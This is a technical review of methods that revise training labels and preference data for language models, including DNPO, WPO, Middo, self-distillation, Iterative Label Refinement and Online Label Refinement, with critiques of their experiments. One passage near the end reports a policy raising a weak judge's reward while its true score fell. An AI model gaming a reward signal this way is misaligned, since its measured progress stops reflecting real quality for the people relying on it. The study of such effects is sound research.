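SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) makes preference pairs without a judge by always marking the stored response as chosen and the model's own response as rejected. This works while the stored responses are better, but eventually it trains the model to avoid some of its best answers. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini rated around 30% of the generated responses as equal to or better than the stored ones.

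Their method, DNPO, therefore decides the labels again before each round. GPT-4o-mini gives the stored response $y$ a score $s$ and the new response $y'$ a score $s'$, both from 0 to 100. The new pair is

$$(y_c, y_r) = \begin{cases} (y, y') & \text{if } s \ge s' \\ (y', y) & \text{if } s' > s \end{cases}$$

Training then uses the DPO loss, with the policy at the start of the round as the reference model.

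For the prompt about the sky, the stored response would be the chosen one in early rounds, when the policy writes at level 3, and the rejected one once the policy writes at level 8. At that point, Filtered DPO would drop the pair, whereas DNPO trains on the new response, so a scoring error can make a bad response a training target.

One example that Yang and colleagues present as a success shows how this can go wrong. A prompt asks for a review of a recently bought item of clothing. The stored response says that the model cannot buy or review clothes, while the generated one describes a soft blue blouse that complements the writer's skin tone. Yang and colleagues count the generated review as the better answer, although the blouse does not exist. The trained model also invents details. When a prompt asked about a wooden wine box that the text barely described, DNPO's model supplied exact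 measurements and a felt lining, while SPIN's model replied that it did not have the details. Yang and colleagues again count DNPO's answer as better.

The paper calls the stored responses human-annotated, but they come from UltraChat, which its own review of earlier work lists among datasets generated by language models. The relabelling step therefore chooses between two models' texts, so the 30% does not show that the model's responses are better than human ones.

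The "noise" in the name refers to a separate part of the method. Yang and colleagues noticed that SPIN's responses barely changed from round to round. They think the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for chosen and rejected responses is so large that the loss becomes too small to drive learning. This does not fit their formula, because the policy starts each round equal to the reference model, so every DPO pair starts with a weight of one half however large the gap is.

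The noise can still strengthen the updates. A small trainable layer adds random noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected response, which on average lowers the response's reference probability. This raises the response's implicit reward, so the pair looks less well learned than it is. With $\beta = 0.1$, a drop of 10 units of log-probability would raise the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.73. The noise layer is trained to narrow the margin between the two responses while the policy is trained to widen it, and a penalty keeps the noise small. In effect, this is a learned version of the margin that some DPO variants subtract.

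Yang and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 UltraChat prompts for several rounds. With DNPO, Zephyr-7B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.7 to 61.2, while with SPIN it stayed near 58.6. Llama-3.2-3B's average rose from 51.4 to 52.8 with DNPO and to 51.7 with SPIN. In a direct comparison after the third round, GPT-4o-mini preferred DNPO's response 57.5% of the time and SPIN's 28.1%. GPT-4o-mini had also chosen DNPO's training labels, so this comparison partly measures how well the policy learned to match its preferences. The benchmark scores do not have that problem, but the gains are small and the tables don't estimate variation between runs.

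### Giving more weight to responses that the policy would write

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) leaves the pairs and their labels alone. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on how likely the current policy is to write the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y_c)\,w(x,y_r)\,\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives its weights from a thought experiment in which the current policy samples pairs of responses forever and keeps only those already in the stored dataset. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, so weighting the pairs by this product should imitate on-policy training without generating any new responses.

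The probability of a whole response is too small and too variable to use directly, so the actual weight is an average over tokens:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_{v} p_t(v)^2}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the policy gives token $v$ at that position. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. Without it, a response would get a low weight merely because the prompt allows many good continuations.

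Suppose the policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every position. The denominator is $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$. A stored response that always uses the least likely token gets a weight of $0.2/0.38$, or about 0.53, while a typical response sampled from the policy gets about 0.94. Training recalculates the weights at each step, so a pair loses influence as the policy moves away from it.

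The averaging makes the weights much flatter than the thought experiment requires. If one 100-token response has an average token probability of 0.5 and another has 0.4, the policy is about five billion times as likely to write the first, but their weights differ by a factor of only 1.25 before the correction for the prompt. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concludes that WPO is not a correct off-policy correction, although WPO consistently improved on DPO in its experiments.

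WPO also doesn't estimate quality. On the sky prompt, when the policy improved from 3 to 8, the weight of the stored response of quality 6 would fall only if the policy had become less likely to generate it. A bad response that the policy was still likely to generate would keep its weight.

Zhou and colleagues trained on 63,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which other models had written, and averaged five runs per setting. They report the win rate against GPT-4-turbo on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the automatic judge's bias towards long answers. WPO had a higher win rate than DPO for both a 7B Mistral model (24.4% against 20.6%) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (33.8% against 28.2%). Standard deviations across runs were 0.5 to 1.4 points. Using the average token probability without the denominator brought the Mistral model to 22.0%, so more than half of its gain depended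 on the denominator's correction.

They then tested weighting by only one of the two responses. Weighting only by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, whereas weighting only by the chosen response was usually worse than plain DPO. A preference pair therefore seems most useful when the rejected response is something the policy would write. This is compatible with Morimura and colleagues' emphasis on good chosen responses, because a chosen response can be useful for its quality even if the policy would rarely produce it.

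On the Mistral model, plain DPO on a new dataset reached 37.9%, far above the result of reweighting the old pairs with WPO. Zhou and colleagues built the new dataset from responses by the starting policy and GPT-4-turbo, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. It differs from the old one in freshness, in the writers and in the judge, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Using WPO on the new dataset raised the result to 42.0%.

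An independent test in text-to-speech was less favourable to WPO. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a speech model on pairs in which a human recording was the chosen response and the model's own speech was the rejected one. A speech recogniser got 3.87% of words wrong for the original model, 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. Two other preference losses lowered the error slightly, to between 3.67% and 3.77%. Both DPO and WPO made the human recordings less probable under the model. WPO reweights DPO's loss, but here that did not stop the loss from making the model worse.

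### Rewriting examples that do not suit the model

Middo, a method by Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), revises data for SFT. It trains a base model for one epoch and then uses the result to look for three kinds of unsuitable examples:

- If an example has a high loss both before and after training, Middo treats it as too difficult. GPT-4o-mini writes a simpler version to replace it.
- If an example has few close neighbours in the model's internal representation, Middo treats the area around it as poorly covered. GPT-4o-mini writes additional examples like it.
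- If the trained model gives an example low marks for clarity, completeness and factuality, GPT-4o-mini improves it.

Unlike PLE's threshold, Middo's cut-off for each signal depends on the data. It is $\tau = \mu + m\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's current mean and standard deviation and $m$ is a fixed number. With $m = 1$, a mean loss of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, Middo would flag losses above 1.6. If the mean later fell to 1.0 and the standard deviation to 0.2, the cut-off would fall to 1.2.

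After the rewriting, training starts again from the base model on the new dataset, so Middo revises targets between training runs more than during one. The trained model's own errors also limit what Middo can correct. If the model has wrongly learned that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, it may give a response with that explanation full marks for factuality.

Tang and colleagues tested Middo on Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with responses from an older OpenAI model. The average score of Llama-3.1-8B on eight benchmarks rose from 32.5 to 39.6 over three rounds, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 35.6 to 51.2. The dataset grew by 11%, to 57,636 examples, although they say that Middo keeps it at its original scale. A fourth round made the model clearly worse.

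Removing the signals one at a time lowered the average score on four of the benchmarks after three rounds, from 39.0 to 36.9 without the loss signal, 35.9 without the neighbour signal and 37.2 without the model's own marks. Each signal seems to help, but each removal also reduces the amount of text from GPT-4o-mini, so these results do not show that the signals pick better examples than random selection would.

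### The same model as student and teacher

PLE shows the policy three rules while it writes a response, then trains it to give the same response without them. Guo and colleagues use a similar method with examples instead of rules. They retrieve related questions and answers, add them to the prompt while the model writes a new answer, and fine-tune the model on that answer without the examples. In 2026, several groups worked on a variant called on-policy self-distillation, in which the copy of the model that sees the extra information writes nothing.

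Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, apply it to problems with a reference solution $y^\star$. The student sees only the problem $x$ and writes a response $\hat y$. The teacher is the same model with the reference solution in its prompt. It reads the student's response and calculates, at every position, how likely each possible next token would be. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the loss as

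$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|} \text{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, \hat y_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero when they agree. Only the student's probabilities change in response to the loss.

Suppose the student has written "17 × 6 =" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to 92 and 0.4 to 102. The teacher, which is the same model given the solution, assigns 0.1 to 92 and 0.9 to 102. The divergence at this position is about 0.55, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Each token has its own target, a set of graded weights similar to those in label distribution learning, whereas RLVR would give the whole response a single reward of 0 or 1.

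The student's responses are always on-policy, but the teacher may not be updated as the student trains. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* defines the teacher and student with the same parameters, while *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes the teacher as a frozen copy of the starting model. A frozen teacher produces new targets for each new response, but it doesn't improve during training. The reference solution is fixed in both cases.

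A fixed reference solution can be a poor guide even when it is correct. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared giving the teacher the reference solution with giving it a step-by-step critique of the student's response. A separate, frozen model wrote the critiques. Training with critiques scored 5.27 points higher than training with reference solutions and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. Their analysis of individual tokens suggests that this is because the reference solution usually differs from the student's response in approach or wording, so it pushes the student to change even correct steps, while a critique mainly affects the tokens where the reasoning fails.

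Other researchers vary the information given to the teacher. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes SD-Zero, in which the model revises its own response after learning only whether it was right, and GATES, which relies on agreement among several of the teacher's attempts instead of assuming that the teacher is correct. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) compares six contexts on programming problems, including hints from another model, feedback on the student's attempt and a control with no added context. The control can show how much of a change comes from the training procedure alone.

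### What the ablations isolate

WPO gives the clearest evidence that revising stored data can help by itself. On UltraFeedback, it uses the same pairs and labels as DPO, with no extra model or new text. Filtered DPO gives nearly as clear evidence. It adds a reward model, but trains it on the same pairs as the policy, so it brings in no new preferences.

The evidence for relabelling is weaker because DNPO combines it with noise. Yang and colleagues tested the two separately on Zephyr-7B. The table shows the gain over plain SPIN in points on the six-benchmark average.

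| Addition to SPIN | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Fixed random noise | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trainable noise | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Relabelling and trainable noise | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Trainable noise alone improved results more than relabelling alone in every round, including the second, in which Yang and colleagues say relabelling had the highest impact. Even fixed random noise, which contains no information about quality, came within about 0.2 points of relabelling. Adding relabelling to trainable noise gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Relabelling may help a little, but most of DNPO's improvement does not depend on correcting the labels.

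Middo's results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. As a control, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer every Alpaca instruction once, without Middo's signals or rounds. They then applied Middo to that dataset too.

| Model and data | Before Middo | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original Alpaca | 32.5 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama, regenerated Alpaca | 40.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
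| Mistral, original Alpaca | 25.0 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 29.7 |
| Mistral, regenerated Alpaca | 34.6 | 34.1 | 35.1 | 32.9 |

For both models, regenerating the responses once beat three rounds of Middo on the original data. Applying Middo to the regenerated responses raised Llama's score by about two points at best. It raised Mistral's score by half a point at best, and had lowered it by 1.7 points by the third round. Most of Middo's gain on the original data therefore comes from better text written by a stronger model.

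Tang and colleagues also trained Llama on only the 8,800 examples that Middo had written. It scored 42.6, higher than with all 57,636 examples or with all 52,002 regenerated responses. The original Alpaca responses seem to have lowered the model's score, and Middo's choice of what to rewrite, or the way it rewrites, may add a couple of points beyond the gain from using GPT-4o-mini.

The value of repeated revision is the least certain. Llama gained 5.0 points in Middo's first round and 2.2 in the next two together, but each round also added more text from GPT-4o-mini. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same number of examples all at once would separate the effect of repeated revision from that of the added text. Filtered DPO needs a comparison with a filter that always samples from the starting policy, since even samples from a policy that never improves would remove mostly weak pairs. The equivalent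 test for WPO would be to calculate the weights once, before training, and keep them fixed.

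## Experiments with deliberately unreliable labels

To test how well a method revises its targets, researchers deliberately corrupt some of the labels in data for which they know the correct answers. They can then check each label the method changed and count it as a repair or a new error. A higher benchmark score does not show that the method revises its targets well, as the tests of Middo and DNPO illustrate.

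The number of labels a method repairs and the number of new errors it introduces both matter. Suppose 400 of 800 labels are wrong and a method changes 200 labels. If 150 changes are repairs and 50 are new errors, 300 wrong labels remain. If there are 100 of each, there are still 400 wrong labels.

The design only works if the researchers know which labels are right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found two datasets where this assumption fails. Earlier researchers had described one set of mathematics labels as 100% wrong, but at least 16% of them were right. Correct labels had been counted as wrong because the dataset stored only one answer to some problems that had several, and because the checking program sometimes failed to match equivalent expressions. In the other dataset, BIRD, which pairs questions with database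 queries meant to answer them, 372 of 600 queries presented as correct needed correction.

### A forerunner: the confidence loss

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as unreliable teachers. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They wanted to imitate a future in which people supervise models that are better than them at the task. The larger model usually did better than its teacher, but not as well as it would have with correct labels.

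To narrow that gap, they added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own predictions. Its effect is the same as training on a mixed target for each class $k$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,t_k + \alpha\,h_k$$

Here $t_k$ is the teacher's probability for the class, and $h_k$ is 1 for the class the student currently predicts and 0 for the others. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 0.3 chance of being true, the student predicts "true", and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The target for "true" is then 0.65, which agrees with the student's prediction rather than the teacher's.

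This is close to Reed and colleagues' mixture, except that the weight on the student's own predictions, $\alpha$, changes. Burns and colleagues start it at zero and raise it early in training, so those predictions count only once the student has learned something about the task.

On language classification tasks with a very weak teacher and GPT-4 as the student, the loss typically let the student recover nearly 80% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels, up from about 25%. If the teacher scored 60 and a student trained on correct labels scored 80, GPT-4's score would rise from 65 to about 76. But the loss also strengthens the student's confident mistakes, and it needs a fixed list of classes, which a written solution to a mathematics problem doesn't have.

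### Iterative Label Refinement

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) extended the weak-teacher experiment to written responses. It made both the demonstrations used for SFT and the comparisons between responses unreliable.

The researchers divided each dataset in half and used the correct responses in one half to train two versions of a small model. One version learned to write demonstrations, and the other learned to pick the better of two responses. The small models then supplied all the supervision for the other half. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD) and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions (SaferPaca). On GSM8K, a 2B model supervised a 7B model, and a 7B model supervised a 70B model. A 2B model also supervised a 7B model on SaferPaca and a 70B model on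 BIRD.

Iterative Label Refinement (ILR) begins with SFT on the weak demonstrations. Each round then has five steps:

1. Split the dataset in half and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model write a new response to every prompt in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to compare the new response with the current demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the new response wins. At most 15% of the dataset can change in one round, and the most confident verdicts go first.
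5. Train a new model on the whole revised dataset, starting again from the original pretrained model.

The split stops a model from copying its own training labels. A model trained on "17 × 6 = 92" will probably write 92 again when given the same prompt, so the comparison would be between two identical wrong answers. A model not trained on this demonstration has a better chance of writing 102. For mathematics and database queries, Ye and colleagues also skip any new response with the same final answer or query result as the old one, so that changes in wording alone don't use up the 15%. Starting again from the pretrained model removes what the previous model learned from demonstrations that have since changed.

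The supervisor's comparisons are essential even though they are unreliable. When Ye and colleagues replaced 15% of the demonstrations each round without any comparison, performance got worse on every task.

They say that the data will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better response more than half the time, but that isn't quite enough. Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which only the new response is right, $b$ the number in which only the old one is right, and $r$ the supervisor's accuracy on such pairs. Ignoring the 15% limit, a round makes $ra$ repairs and $(1-r)b$ new errors, so the data improves only if

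$$r > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time. If only the new response is right in 200 pairs and only the old one is right in 100, the supervisor repairs 120 demonstrations and introduces 40 errors. After several rounds the demonstrations are better, so the two counts might be reversed. The same supervisor would then repair 60 demonstrations and introduce 80 errors, and would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to improve the data. ILR therefore needs a better supervisor, or better new responses, in later rounds.

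The accuracy of the demonstrations rose over the rounds even with the weak supervisor. With a perfect supervisor, it approached or passed the accuracy of a model trained on correct responses. ILR beat DPO in all four settings. The table gives the 7B model's percentage accuracy on GSM8K with the 2B model as supervisor.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
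| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO comparing new responses with the weak demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| DPO with a correction for random errors (cDPO) | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |

ILR leads DPO by only half a point after the first round but by nearly four points after the fourth. ILR's small drop at the end is consistent with the supervisor starting to make more mistakes as the demonstrations improved, though it could also be chance. On GSM8K, ILR helped more when a 7B model supervised a 70B model.

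The BIRD result calls for more caution because Ye and colleagues treated BIRD's own queries as correct, both to train the supervisor and to score the outcome. If the sample that Zhu and Kang checked is typical, more than half of the training queries contain errors, so some of the "new errors" on BIRD may actually be corrections.

### Why DPO failed to improve on SFT

DPO trained on the same kind of unreliable comparisons improved little or not at all on the SFT model. Ye and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization, in which training follows a flawed measure of quality so far that real quality falls. A small $\beta$, which lets the policy move far from the SFT model, worked best with a perfect judge because the policy could move towards better responses. It made the policy worse with the weak judge, where only a large $\beta$ gave any improvement.

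A large $\beta$ is also a problem because it prevents the large changes needed to correct mistakes the SFT model learned from the weak demonstrations. ILR can make large changes because it trains a new model each round. After one round, its models were already much further from the first SFT model than DPO's were.

Two other results support this account. DPO improved the SFT model when a perfect judge supplied the comparisons, so the weak demonstrations alone do not explain DPO's failure. DPO also did better when Ye and colleagues gave it less feedback of higher quality. After one round, accuracy on GSM8K was about 36% with the 15% most confident comparisons and 32% with all of them. Corrections for random errors helped little, probably because the weak judge's errors are systematic. If it misjudges one type of wrong solution, it will do so each time that type appears.

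The third row of the table tests another possible explanation for ILR's lead, its choice of pairs. ILR compares new responses with the stored demonstrations, while ordinary DPO compares two new responses with each other. Giving DPO the same kind of pairs as ILR raised its final accuracy by less than a point, so the choice of pairs explains little of the lead. Two other differences remain, because ILR imitates the winning responses and restarts from the pretrained model. Running DPO from the pretrained model's SFT stage each round, on the revised demonstrations, would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

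These results seem to contradict those of Geng and colleagues, who found that SFT on weak models' responses did harm while DPO on pairs of weak responses helped. The results probably differ because the comparisons were not equally reliable. Geng and colleagues took the chosen response from a stronger model than the rejected one, so the order was usually right even when both responses were poor. Ye and colleagues made the order unreliable, which removed the information DPO learns from.

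### Supervisors with too little time

Small models may not make the same mistakes as people, so Ye and colleagues also recruited online workers. The workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses to ordinary instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two responses. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B and gave each method 1,000 new comparisons in each of two rounds.

One worker explained "random forest" as a forest that does not appear on maps. Another worker replaced this with a generated response that correctly described the machine-learning method. In both rounds, for more than 20% of the prompts, workers were at least moderately confident that the generated response was better, although they chose fewer generated responses in the second round.

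ILR again did better than DPO. With a small $\beta$, DPO improved quickly and then stalled, and with a large one it improved slowly. This pattern most resembled the earlier experiments with weak demonstrations and a *reliable* judge. Ye and colleagues conclude that people can compare ordinary responses fairly well even in a hurry, so this study is weaker evidence about tasks that people cannot judge. GPT-4o scored the trained models, and these prompts had no list of correct answers, so repairs and new errors cannot be counted as they can in the mathematics experiments.

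### Wrong answers that the policy can and cannot reach

In SFT, every wrong demonstration affects the policy, but in RLVR a wrong label can reward only solutions that the policy writes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two kinds of wrong label in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* An inactive noisy label is a wrong answer that the policy never produces, while an active one is a wrong answer that it sometimes produces.

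The arithmetic of GRPO shows why this matters. GRPO gives each sampled solution an advantage, which sets how strongly training makes that solution more or less likely:

$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Suppose the problem is 17 × 6 and the policy writes eight solutions. Five end in 102, two in 92 and one in 97.

- If the stored answer is 102, the five correct solutions have an advantage of 0.77 and the other three have −1.29.
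- If it is 92, an active noisy label, the two solutions ending in 92 have an advantage of 1.73. The other six, including all the correct ones, have −0.58.
- If it is "blue", an inactive noisy label, every solution earns zero and the advantages are all zero. The policy learns nothing from the problem.

Yang and colleagues formally define a noisy label as inactive if its probability under the policy is exactly zero. Language models give almost any string at least a tiny probability, so nearly every label would be active by that definition. In practice, a label is active when its answer appears among the samples. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 8% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.25 in about 90%. A label can also change from active to inactive as the policy learns.

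### Online Label Refinement

Yang and colleagues trained a policy on a mixture of right and wrong labels. Early in training, it improved even on the wrongly labelled problems. Their explanation is that the policy learned methods from the correctly labelled problems that it could use everywhere, and they support this with theorems that assume the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one. Later in training, the policy kept improving on the correctly labelled problems but fell behind on the others.

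Online Label Refinement (OLR) tries to use the policy's early progress before the wrong labels undo it. In every epoch, it records the majority answer for each problem and the share of the samples that gave it. After an early phase without any changes, it replaces the stored answer with the majority answer if two conditions hold:

1. The majority share is rising. OLR fits a straight line to the shares from all epochs so far and requires a slope above 0.05.
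2. The current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority answer most often so far.

Take the problem 17 × 6 again, with 92 as the stored answer. Suppose 102 is the majority answer in three successive epochs, with shares of 3/8, 4/8 and 5/8. The slope is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i (i-\bar{i})(p_i-\bar{p})}{\sum_i (i-\bar{i})^2} = \frac{(-1)(-0.125) + (0)(0) + (1)(0.125)}{(-1)^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} = 0.125$$

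where $i$ is the epoch, $p_i$ is the majority share in that epoch, and a bar marks an average. The slope is above 0.05 and the majority answer has not changed, so 102 replaces 92 once the early phase is over. That phase lasts five epochs in the experiments, so a real decision would use at least six shares.

The slope alone is not enough because it does not depend on which answer leads. If 92 had led in the first two epochs and 102 in the third, with the same shares, the slope would still be 0.125, but the second condition would block the change because 92 had led more often.

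As printed, the rule can undo a correct label change when the policy stops improving, even if it has not got worse at the problem. OLR decides again in each epoch and goes back to the original label whenever a condition fails. Suppose the share for 102 rises from 3/8 to 6/8 over four epochs and stays there, while the other two samples give 92. OLR would use 102 in epochs six to eight. By epoch nine, the flat stretch has lowered the slope to about 0.04, so 92 becomes the target again and the two wrong solutions earn the reward. A rule that kept a label once it had corrected it, or that also accepted a high and stable share, would avoid this.

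### What OLR repaired

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive noise, they replaced correct answers with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers that the model itself produced during training. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training.

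| Wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

OLR improves the score in every row. At 50% inactive noise, it raises the average from 36.1 to 44.9. OLR reaches the same score at 10% inactive noise, but adds only 0.4 points there because the noise does little damage. Active noise does more damage. At 90%, GRPO makes the model worse than it was before training, and OLR only brings it back to about where it started.

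In training at 50% active noise, OLR selected over 40% of both the correctly and the wrongly labelled problems, and more than 90% of the selected majority answers were correct. In round numbers, if it selected 160 of the 400 wrong labels and 95% of those majority answers were right, it would repair 152 labels. At the same rates, it would introduce eight errors among the 400 correct labels. Dropping either of its selection conditions lowered the accuracy of the selected answers by about 20 points.

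This is good evidence that OLR repairs more labels than it spoils. The benchmark gains are harder to trust. With active noise, OLR scores 38.7 when 30% of the labels are wrong and 41.9 when 50% are, though more wrong labels should not help. Stranger still, GRPO without OLR scores 40.5 when trained on 4,000 problems with 50% inactive noise but 44.5 when trained on 800 problems with 10% noise, even though the first set has 2,000 correct labels and the second only 720. Either inactive labels do some harm beyond wasting samples, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Yang and colleagues give one result for each setting and do not include a run with clean labels.

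The results also depend heavily on the slope threshold. These are the average scores at 50% noise:

| Slope threshold | 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive noise | 38.4 | 40.2 | 44.9 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 37.7 |
| Active noise | 37.4 | 35.4 | 41.9 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

The main experiments use a threshold of 0.05. Raising or lowering it slightly reduces the score by around five points or more, and at 0.025 with active noise, OLR does no better than plain GRPO, which scores 35.5. With active noise, the score shows a similar peak when the length of the early phase is varied. A small change to the threshold should change only some of the replacements, so such a sharp peak seems partly due to luck.

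Removing the slope condition lowers the benchmark average to 38.3 with inactive noise and 37.0 with active noise. Removing the consistency condition lowers it to 36.9 and 37.2, respectively. Moving the threshold by 0.025 causes nearly as large a drop, which weakens these ablations as evidence that both conditions are useful. The direct counts of correct and incorrect replacements are better evidence.

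Yang and colleagues also compared OLR with TTRL, a method that ignores the given labels and always rewards the majority answer. TTRL averaged 36.9, about the same as GRPO with half the labels wrong and well below OLR at its best setting. But on three tests outside mathematics, TTRL averaged 57.7, while OLR averaged 53.9 with active noise and 61.0 with inactive noise. A common method from image classification, which trains mainly on examples with a low loss, cut the mathematics average to 18.1 under active noise. It failed because a low loss in RLVR often means that all the samples passed or all of them failed, which leaves nothing to learn.

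The gains were much smaller on other models. On Qwen3-8B-Base with 50% noise, OLR raised the mathematics average by 0.3 points with inactive noise and 1.2 with active noise. On an 8B Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it added 0.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. On the original 4B model with 4,000 problems, it still added 5.6 and 3.6.

### How much noise can RLVR tolerate?

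Label repair would have little value if RLVR already coped well with wrong rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report considerable tolerance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with a reward for each of three tests a program passed. With a set probability, they swapped passes and failures on every test for a whole group of solutions.

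With clean rewards, the model's average score late in training was 0.890 out of 1. With noise of up to 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it was about two points lower. At 40% and above, it dropped substantially. These estimates are rough because the validation set has only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference from clean rewards runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

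The explanation lies in how the errors occur. Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses all the advantages, so with an error probability of $p$ the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20% noise, the average policy update points in the right direction with 60% of its normal strength. Plesner and colleagues also redraw the errors at random each time a problem comes up. If a problem comes up ten times, about eight updates go in the right direction and two in the wrong one, so the errors largely cancel. Errors from a wrong stored answer never cancel, because it rewards the same mistake all ten times.

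Zhu and Kang tested persistent errors by removing the accidentally correct answers from supposedly 100% wrong mathematics data and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on what was left. The model scored 8.5% to 10% lower than with clean labels, and no better than when any answer in the right format earned the reward. With half the labels wrong, five variants of GRPO, including some designed for noisy rewards, still scored 3.1% to 7.3% lower than ordinary GRPO on clean data. None of the five variants changes the stored answers, so these results are not evidence against OLR.

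The following table sets the experiments side by side.

| Error | Is it the same each time? | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test results in a group reversed | No | 20% | Within 1 point of clean rewards |
| All test results in a group reversed | No | 30% | About 2 points below clean rewards |
| Stored answer is the starting model's own wrong answer | Yes | 10% | 1.5% below clean labels |
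| Stored answer is the starting model's own wrong answer | Yes | 100% | 8.5% to 10% below clean labels |
| Stored answer is a string the model is unlikely to write | Yes | 50% | 8.4 points below the same test with 10% noise |

At low noise, the results agree fairly well. Persistent errors at a rate of 10% caused a 1.5% loss, which is well within the uncertainty of the programming experiment. The results diverge at higher error rates, where persistence matters more. The tasks, models and scores also differ, so the table cannot show how much each difference contributes.

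The pattern of errors within a group matters too. At 10% noise, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.891 when whole groups were reversed, 0.864 when individual solutions were reversed, and 0.854 when individual test results were reversed. Later groups cancel out a reversed group, but errors on individual solutions also scramble the ranking of solutions within a group.

Plesner and colleagues came closer to studying persistent errors when they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30B judge, the best score was 0.871, against 0.900 for real tests. With a 4B judge, the best score was only 0.704, and the true score then declined while the reward from the judge kept rising. A judge that wrongly passes a certain kind of code will do so again, and the policy can learn to write more of it. These were single runs, but they fit the other evidence.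 Plesner and colleagues do not claim that RLVR tolerates persistent errors.

Persistent errors also limit OLR. In the wrong-label experiment, the policy earned rewards 149% higher than with clean labels because the stored answers were mistakes the same model already tended to make. Training then made it more confident in them. In this setting, a wrong answer could lead in every epoch with a rising share, which would meet both of OLR's conditions, and OLR would replace the wrong label with the same wrong answer. OLR works when training on correct labels elsewhere in the data improves the policy faster than the wrong label harms it, which cannot happen if there are no correct labels.

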